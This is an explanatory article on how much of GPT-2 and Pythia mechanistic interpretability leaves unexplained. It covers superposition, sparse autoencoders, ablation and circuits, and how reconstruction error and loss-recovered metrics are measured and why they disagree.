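# How Much of the Most-Studied Language Models Is Still Unexplained

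## What does it mean for part of a language model to be unexplained?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets the numbers inside it, so its engineers do not know in advance how it will reach its predictions. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out afterwards by studying the network's internal computations. Two families of fairly small models, GPT-2 and Pythia, have long been among its main test subjects. Researchers have analyzed them with many methods, and each method has left something unexplained. The unexplained part is whatever a particular method, applied to a particular model, fails to account for. It differs from method to method, so no single percentage describes how much of GPT-2 is unexplained.

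### GPT-2 and Pythia

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, whose training consisted only of predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model comes in four sizes, and OpenAI released the smallest first because it feared misuse of the largest. That smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (The technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, prints 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected.)

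Four years later, the research group EleutherAI built Pythia for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model received the same text in the same order. The group published 154 snapshots of each model, called checkpoints, and tools that reconstruct the exact text used in each training step. Researchers can therefore look for when a component appeared and check what the training text contained just before. GPT-2 has only one public checkpoint per model and a public sample of its training text.

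Neither family is capable by present standards, but both take little compute to run, and anyone can download them. Good software also supports them. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and could load both through TransformerLens, a library for inspecting a model's internals. The strongest reason to study these models may now be that so many other researchers have used them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose a standard task for GPT-2 small partly so that its results could be compared with existing work. The literature is so well known that GPT-5, a much later OpenAI model, listed the parts of one published GPT-2 small mechanism in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credited the discovery to the wrong laboratory.

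### From tokens to a prediction

A model of this kind first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them and handles up to 1,024 at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small and 512 in the smallest Pythia. This list, which changes as it passes through the layers, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Writing h for the residual stream and leaving out a rescaling step, one layer of GPT-2 does this:

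h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

(Pythia feeds the same h to both halves of the layer and adds both results.) Because every step is an addition, the final list equals the starting one plus the contributions of all the attention and MLP layers. A last matrix converts this list into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. For example, in the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name to that position, which makes "Mary" more likely as the next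 token.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values belongs to one neuron, so the 12 layers contain 36,864 neurons. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the residual stream or inside an MLP.

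### Visible, and still unexplained

Researchers can read all 124 million parameters, record every activation for any sentence, and change either to see what happens. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and observes that having all the parameters and activations is still not an explanation.

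Part of a language model is unexplained when people lack a description of it that they can use. GPT-2's parameters and the rules of arithmetic are enough to reproduce every output, but nobody can reason with that account. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The work can fall short at any of these steps.

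Whether a part meets this standard depends on people as well as on the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a network may use a unit of information consistently across many contexts even though the unit matches no human category. A part may lack a description because nobody has studied it hard enough or because people have no good word for it.

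### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Neurons were the obvious parts to study first because the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours one meaning per neuron. The residual stream has no such natural units, because one could rotate it and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour.

Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they become active for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The review by Sharkey and colleagues reports similar mixtures in attention heads.

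The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions, which have to share because there are too few dimensions for each colour to have its own.

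In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network that learned to do this. It had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

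Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along its neighbour's direction. A nonlinear function can filter out this faint false signal if few features are active at once, but when many are active, the false signals add up. Interference is easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream could in principle represent far more than 768 features.

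Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that superposition is the cause. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four situations are equally common and never overlap, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and so produces a neuron that responds to two situations even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found the MLP's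 wide inner layer more interpretable.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that share a crowded space, researchers need a way to find the directions. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, became the standard tool. It is a small separate network that rebuilds a language model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For an activation x, their version computes:

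c = ReLU(Mx + b)

SAE(x) = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The first line is the encoder. It compares x with every direction in the dictionary M, adds an offset b, and uses ReLU to set negative results to zero. The result, c, is the sparse code, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each direction f by its entry in the code and adds up the results. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, or a feature when people take it to stand for a concept. A dictionary twice as wide as Pythia-70M's residual stream has 1,024 latents. Bricken and colleagues used separate weights for the encoder and decoder and trained much wider dictionaries, with up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

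Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss small:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in the code, weighted by α. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate.

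The two terms conflict. When α is zero, nothing in the loss keeps the SAE's code sparse, so the SAE can reconstruct an activation well without making it any easier to read. As α rises, fewer latents are active and the reconstruction gets worse, as Cunningham and colleagues saw in their dictionaries. Some error therefore comes from keeping the description short. The encoder's simplicity may add more, since finding the best sparse code exactly is intractable in general and an SAE only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limitation on purpose because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself could not access.

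A latent can look quite convincing. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, lists one from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small that raises the logits of "languages", "Arabic", "English" and "Hindi". None of the stream's 768 coordinates contributes more than about 0.5% of the latent's direction, so someone examining them one at a time would have missed it.

### Ablation and circuits

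A latent or a head may be active without mattering to the output. To test whether a component matters, researchers use ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The result depends on the replacement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later layers depend on a component's usual average value. They instead used the component's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about which name a head is passing on but keeps the information that it is passing on a name. A third option is to substitute the component's output on a different, specific input.

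Ablation also changes the model being studied. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads copied it instead. So a component can look unimportant under ablation even though the intact model relies on it.

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. They first draw the whole model as a graph. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small (the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the output) and roughly 32,000 connections between them. Researchers then ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and compare what is left with the full model. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph, and can also use SAE latents as nodes.

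### Three kinds of remainder

Each of these approaches leaves something different unexplained. An SAE leaves reconstruction error, the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction SAE(x). Researchers measure this error as a share of the activation's variance, or by how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A circuit leaves the behaviour that it fails to reproduce. Any way of dividing a model can also produce parts that nobody can describe well. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of latents, then measured how well each description predicted the latent's activity on other text, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the best description scored 0.57. The worst, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it had no predictive value.

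A model can be well explained by one of these measures and poorly explained by another. The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person receiving the drink. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that does most of this task, so the share of the behaviour left unexplained is fairly small. But they left every MLP layer running as normal and did not investigate what the MLPs contribute. The model still performed well when they disabled any single MLP after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they disabled all of those at once. The circuit therefore depends on 11 MLP layers, containing 33,792 neurons, whose role in the task it does not describe.

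## How is the unexplained part measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers measure an SAE's error either in the activations or in the model's predictions, and the two measures can rank the same SAEs in opposite orders. Both also depend on choices unrelated to the SAE, such as which tokens they test it on.

### Error in the activations

The standard measure at the layer itself is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

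FVU = mean of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and both means run over all the test tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. An SAE that always output x̄ would have an FVU of 1, and a worse one would have an FVU above 1.

Some papers report quantities that look similar to FVU but are not FVU. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), on GPT-2 small, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), on two Pythia models, divide ‖x − SAE(x)‖ by ‖x‖ without squaring the lengths or subtracting the average. Squaring alone would turn an error of 0.30 into 0.09.

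Even the standard formula can mislead, because a few directions may hold most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, allowing 64 active latents per token. In GPT-2 small, a single direction held 97% of the variance. The cause is a small number of tokens, mainly the first in each passage, where a few coordinates take enormous values. If w is that direction's share of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

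FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

The SAE rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly. It left 14% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that variance was only about 3% of the total, so the overall FVU was 0.4%. The dominant direction matters to the model, since attention heads use these extreme tokens as a place to put attention. Both figures are correct, but the 14% is a better guide to how well the SAE captures the other 767 directions.

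### Damage to the predictions

To measure the effect on predictions, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with SAE(x), and let the later layers continue from there. They then compare the model's loss with and without the splice. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The simplest measure is the raw rise:

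rise in loss = L_spliced − L_model

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Delisle and Tan's SAE raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.081 nats and its perplexity by 8%. In Pythia-160M the loss rose by 0.159 nats and the perplexity by 17%, although the SAEs left almost the same share of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction (14% and 15%).

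Squared error counts a mistake equally in every direction, whereas later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations before training so that no direction dominated. The total FVU more than doubled, yet the spliced model's loss fell from 2.50 to 2.46. In GPT-2 small, however, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the rise in loss closely followed the reconstruction error among SAEs of one type with the same L0. But at equal reconstruction error, their TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents on each token, raised the loss less than other types did.

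The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss changes among the others. Suppose that a model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 40% and "the" 10%, and that after the splice it gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If "Mary" is correct, the loss has not changed at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the intact model's probability for v and q is the spliced model's. In the example, the sum is about 0.42 nats. If the test text had been sampled from the intact model's distribution, the average KL would equal the expected rise in loss. On real text the two differ, and KL is the stricter test of whether the spliced model behaves like the original.

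### The baseline problem

A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Many papers therefore report loss recovered, which places the spliced model on a scale between the intact model and an ablated one:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_model)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) scores SAEs on a scale from 0%, for one that always outputs zeros (zero ablation), to 100%, for one that reconstructs its input perfectly. Some faithfulness scores for circuits have the same form.

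Take an invented example. A model has a loss of 3.30 nats, replacing its residual stream with zeros raises the loss to 10.30, and splicing in an SAE gives 3.65. Then:

loss recovered = (10.30 − 3.65) / (10.30 − 3.30) = 6.65 / 7.00 = 95%

The loss has risen by 0.35 nats, which raises perplexity from about 27 to 38, a 42% increase. The score is high because the baseline, the zero-ablated model, is very poor. In this example it does little better than a model that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability, which would have a loss of about 10.8.

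A milder ablation lowers the score even if the SAE stays the same. If replacing each activation with the average one gave a loss of 6.80, loss recovered would be 3.15 / 3.50, or 90%. If it gave 5.05, loss recovered would be 80%. The choice of site also affects how severe the ablation is. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing one attention layer's output leaves the rest of the stream in place.

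Comparing Pythia models of different sizes gives a sense of how easy it is to score well when zero ablation is the baseline. On the same test text, Delisle and Tan measured losses of 3.19 for Pythia-1.4B and 2.97 for Pythia-6.9B, with no SAE involved. If the ablated loss is again taken as 10.30, replacing the larger model with the smaller one would recover 97% of the loss, even though the smaller model has a fifth of the parameters and explains nothing about how the larger one works. Pythia-70M, with a loss of 4.54 and about a hundredth of the 6.9B model's parameters, would still recover 79%.

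Scores also bunch together near the top of this scale. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B that scored 97.9% on loss recovered with an average of 107 active latents and 99.7% with 1,924. The two scores differ by less than two points, even though 1,924 active latents are hardly a short description of a residual stream that has only 2,304 numbers.

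Zero ablation is still a common baseline. Mendoza-Smith (2026) uses it for Pythia, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses it for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M but also reports the raw rise in loss. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation instead. Because the baselines differ, "95% of loss recovered" may not mean the same thing in two papers.

### Loss measured in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a scale that doesn't require ablation. They estimated the training compute needed to produce an ordinary language model with the same loss as the spliced one, and expressed it as a share of the original model's training compute.

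Small differences in loss can be expensive because training has diminishing returns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on removing capabilities from language models, points out that going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. It converts losses to compute by fitting a curve in which loss falls as a power of the compute C:

L = α × C^(−β)

Comparing the spliced and intact models on such a curve gives:

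C_spliced / C_model = (L_model / L_spliced)^(1/β)

With an invented β of 0.05, the earlier example becomes (3.30 / 3.65)²⁰, or about 0.13. This means that with the SAE that recovered 95% of the loss inserted, the model performs about as well as one trained with 13% of the original compute. With a β of 0.1, the figure would be about 37%, so the result depends strongly on the fitted curve. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which uses a similar conversion, notes that the same gap in loss corresponds to different gaps in compute depending on the test data and model size.

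Gao and colleagues applied their measure to the largest SAE they trained, which had 16 million latents and worked on one layer of GPT-4. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) listed this among the method's limitations. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale, a figure Gao and colleagues reported in a footnote.

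The 10% figure shows that a reconstruction scoring above 98% lost the improvement that came from most of GPT-4's training compute. It does not mean that the SAE explained a tenth of GPT-4, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still predict a great deal of text well, and the reconstruction may have lost mostly the harder predictions. The figure also does not measure whether the 16 million latents were understandable.

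Few researchers have used the measure since. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues reported their figure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the only other published figure they knew of was the one for GPT-4. They split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into many simple parts, ran the model with different selections of those parts, and looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during its training. The last column below is a hypothetical addition that assumes an ablated loss of 10.30.

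| What they ran | Loss | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the parts together | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Parts judged unnecessary weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% | 98.3% |
| Only the parts judged most important | 3.02 | 8% | 95.9% |

A rise of 0.01 nats, too small to see on most charts, corresponds to 18% of the training compute. These results are not directly comparable with the 10% for GPT-4, because Bushnaq and colleagues replaced weights throughout their model, while the GPT-4 SAE replaced one layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that the comparison assumes both models had used their training compute about equally well. Reading the loss off the model's own training curve probably gives a more favorable result than training a separate model with less compute, because a model partway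 through training has usually not yet had the final drop in loss that comes from lowering the learning rate.

The measure is practical for Pythia because its checkpoints provide a training curve for each model. GPT-2 lacks these checkpoints, so researchers would have to train comparison models.

### When two figures can be compared

An SAE can lower its error simply by using a longer description. In one of Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2 small, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 cut the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction from 18% to 11%. Doubling the dictionary size, with 64 active latents, cut it from 15% to 13%. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having a latent for each, but nobody would learn anything from it.

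The result also depends on the layer. Using the same SAE settings and text, Delisle and Tan got a spliced loss of 3.23 at the middle of Pythia-1.4B and 3.67 at its final layer.

Even for a single SAE, FVU depends on the test text. Delisle and Tan measured the FVU of a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. It was 2.4% on 128-token passages, 4.0% when the first token of each passage was left out, and 12% on 2,049-token passages. FVU was higher on the longer passages because they contain proportionally fewer of the extreme tokens, so the dominant direction, which the SAE reconstructs easily, made up 33% of the variance instead of 88%. Outside that direction, the error fell slightly, from 19% to 18%.

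Excluding first tokens does not solve the problem for every model. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 small, but only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

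Rescaling the activations can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small shift and rescale each activation to a standard length before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, with 131,072 latents, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 14.6% on the rescaled activations. Their own SAE, with 3,072 latents, had an FVU of 0.4% on activations that had not been rescaled. That is over 30 times lower, but outside the dominant direction the two FVUs were similar, at 15% and 14%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the figures come from different layers and different values of L0.

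To find out whether the unexplained part has shrunk over time, researchers would need to keep several things the same:

- the model, the layer, and the place within the layer (residual stream, attention output or MLP output)
- the test text, the length of the passages and the tokens left out
- the error formula and any rescaling, with the error outside a dominant direction reported separately
- L0 and the size of the dictionary, or else a full curve of error against L0 for each method
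- the ablation baseline, or better, all three losses, from which readers can work out any version of loss recovered

Published figures from different years rarely meet these conditions, so rerunning old and new SAEs on the same test is safer. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* compares each of its new SAEs with the existing one it was built from, using the same activations and matching L0 to within 2%. The new SAE had a lower reconstruction error in all eight pairs, which covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

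## What is in the error that sparse autoencoders leave?

The error probably has several parts. One part is features that the dictionary has no latent for, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. Another stays about the same size in some layers however large the dictionary is, and nobody has established what it consists of. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which have large public collections of SAEs. Researchers have run only a few of the same tests on GPT-2 and Pythia.

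### A floor under the error

If SAEs only lacked size, their error should fall toward zero as they grew. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and found that a curve with a constant added fitted their results much better than one without:

error = a × n^(−b) + e

Here n is the number of latents, and a, b and e are fitted numbers. The first term is a power law that shrinks toward zero as n grows, leaving the constant e.

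They print fitted numbers only for GPT-4. Their full formula also depends on how many latents are active on each token. With 32 active, it works out at about:

FVU = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

By this formula, a dictionary with 16 million latents leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the constant makes up two thirds of that. The rest is the power-law term, which takes about 70 times as many latents to halve. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the constant only to about 18% of the variance.

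Gao and colleagues also fitted the error against training compute and got a constant of 9%. The two constants need not match, because training for the compute fit stopped at the point that made the best use of compute, while training for the other fit continued until the error stopped improving. But both constants are extrapolations, not direct measurements of what an SAE could never learn.

One reading of a constant above zero is that, at any dictionary size people could realistically train, part of the activation does not consist of the recurring directions that extra latents pick up. The constant can't hold at every size, since an infinitely wide dictionary would have no error, even with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the unexplained part may be unstructured noise. Noise has no recurring directions, so adding latents would reduce it extremely slowly,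 and a term that shrinks slowly enough looks like a constant.

It is unclear whether GPT-2 small has such a floor. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on its layer 8, but they give no constant for it. They say only that each of their results either was qualitatively similar for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 or came from just one of them. In Delisle and Tan's experiment on GPT-2 small, one doubling of the dictionary cut the error outside the dominant direction from 18% to 15%, and the next cut it from 15% to 13%. The gains were shrinking, as they would if there were a floor. However, about a fifth of the latents in the largest dictionary practically never activated, compared with almost none in the smallest, and this could account for most of the slowdown.

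### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied what the error contains by trying to predict it. They used 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2. They did not test GPT-2 or Pythia. They collected about 247,000 activations from text in the Pile, fitted their predictions on 150,000 of them and tested those predictions on the rest.

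They first tried to predict the size of the error. For each SAE, they looked for a single vector a that brought a·x as close as possible to ‖x − SAE(x)‖², the squared length of the error on that token. The predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in this quantity (R²), and were better in the middle layers than in the first and last few. In Gemma 2 9B, simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the model's loss, did much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

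Missing features would produce this result. Suppose that the error consists of two perpendicular features, with unit vectors f₁ and f₂, and that each is either off or on at a fixed strength, 2 for f₁ and 3 for f₂. The squared length of the error is 4 when only f₁ is on, 9 when only f₂ is on, and 13 when both are. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to both features, the dot product of the activation with a = 2f₁ + 3f₂ equals the squared length in each case. Real features vary in strength and are not quite perpendicular, so the prediction would be good but not perfect.

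Predicting the direction of the error as well as its size is harder. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B so that Bx came as close as possible to the whole error vector. The R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents. Missing features could again explain why the prediction works at all. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, its direction appears in the error whenever the feature is present, and a matrix can pick that direction out of x.

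SAEs make their reconstructions too short, but this doesn't fully explain why a matrix can predict their error from x. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, and a matrix could predict that shortfall by returning a small copy of x. If the matrix did only that, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual cosine similarity was about 0.5.

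### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Adding the predicted error to the reconstruction gives SAE(x) + Bx. Whatever this still fails to explain is the nonlinear error, the part that no linear function of the activation predicts:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx)

This quantity stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle of their models. It fell when more latents were active. It also fell somewhat with dictionary size at the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined this way, two in each model, but they treat that decline as uncertain because they had fewer SAEs to compare there. The constant result therefore comes from only two layers and may not be typical.

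For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they split the total error into three parts:

- Nonlinear error is the flat part just described.
- Absent features are the part that a larger dictionary would remove, according to a power law plus a constant fitted to the total error.
- Linear error is what lies between the constant and the flat line. A matrix can predict it from the activation, but the fitted curve implies that it would remain in a dictionary of any size.

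Only the nonlinear part of the error is measured directly. The split between absent features and linear error depends on where the fitted curve levels off, which is at a size beyond the largest SAE studied.

The same pattern appears on individual tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by one fixed number. This worked well for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, although less well when the two SAEs were far apart in size. Large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linearly predictable error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear error on each token hardly changed.

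### Is the nonlinear part different in kind?

If the nonlinear error were just more missing features, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues tested this using an SAE with about 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal in size. They trained one new SAE on the linearly predictable error and a second on the nonlinear error. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the second left 59%. When another language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 random latents from each, the descriptions for the linear error were about five percentage points better at predicting where a latent would be active.

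Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE for the linear part left more than half of it unexplained, which is a poor result if that part consists mostly of ordinary features that no latent represents yet. A further test supports the distinction more clearly. The size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error.

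Engels and colleagues propose an explanation in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, meaning anything that a few directions cannot capture. The SAE's error then has three sources:

error = missing features + dense component + the SAE's own mistakes

The SAE's own mistakes arise when it has a latent for a feature but gets the feature's direction or strength slightly wrong. On this account, the linear part of the error is mostly missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's own mistakes.

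They tested the idea using an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew the true features of these. They removed some latents, added noise to imitate the dense component or the SAE's mistakes, and used the same regression to estimate how much of each kind of noise they had added. Their estimates had correlations with the true amounts of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the mistakes. But the method failed when they built artificial activations from random directions, even without noise. The explanation therefore depends on the model's real features being arranged much like an SAE's latents, which nobody can yet verify.

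If the nonlinear error comes from the SAE's mistakes, a better encoder might reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds the sparse code for each token step by step. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. This suggests that a poor choice of latents is not the main source of that error, although gradient pursuit is only an approximate search. They had slightly more success using reconstructions from SAEs on the preceding layer and on the attention and MLP outputs, which predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

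### Rare features

Features too rare for the dictionary are the best-supported ingredient of the error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how they would produce a power law. Suppose that every feature is simply on or off, and that the i-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. An SAE reduces its loss most by learning common features, so the best SAE with N latents learns the N most common ones. The error that remains comes from all the rarer features, and adding up their frequencies gives:

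error ∝ N^(−α)

This curve falls toward zero, so rare features can account for the shrinking term in Gao and colleagues' formula but not for the constant.

There is more direct evidence that even very large dictionaries miss some of a model's features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million latents contained features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

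A feature that is rare in general text may be common in specialist text, so O'Neill and colleagues tested whether SAEs do better when trained on a single domain. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Their latents were also more specific to medicine. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, whereas the Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text included one for "often" and one for "a" and "an".

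The medical SAEs left less total error than the Gemma Scope SAEs, but a larger share of it was nonlinear, meaning that a matrix could not predict it from the activation. This is what we would expect if the medical SAEs had learned many of the missing features and left the nonlinear error behind. It is less clear whether the amount of nonlinear error changed. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for their SAEs, which implies more nonlinear error in absolute terms because FVU is a share of the original variance, but they also describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller. Their experiment supports the idea that training on a narrower range of text recovers missing features, but it does not show that doing so reduces the nonlinear error.

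### Dense latents

SAEs rely on each feature being absent from most tokens, but some latents, called dense latents, activate on 10% to 50% of tokens. For some time, researchers could not tell whether dense latents were a by-product of training or reflected something in the model.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which are active much of the time, reflect something in the model's activations. Using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they deleted the directions that an SAE's dense latents covered from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not get rid of the dense latents. The SAE was therefore responding to something in the residual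 stream that is itself active much of the time.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity cannot go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2.

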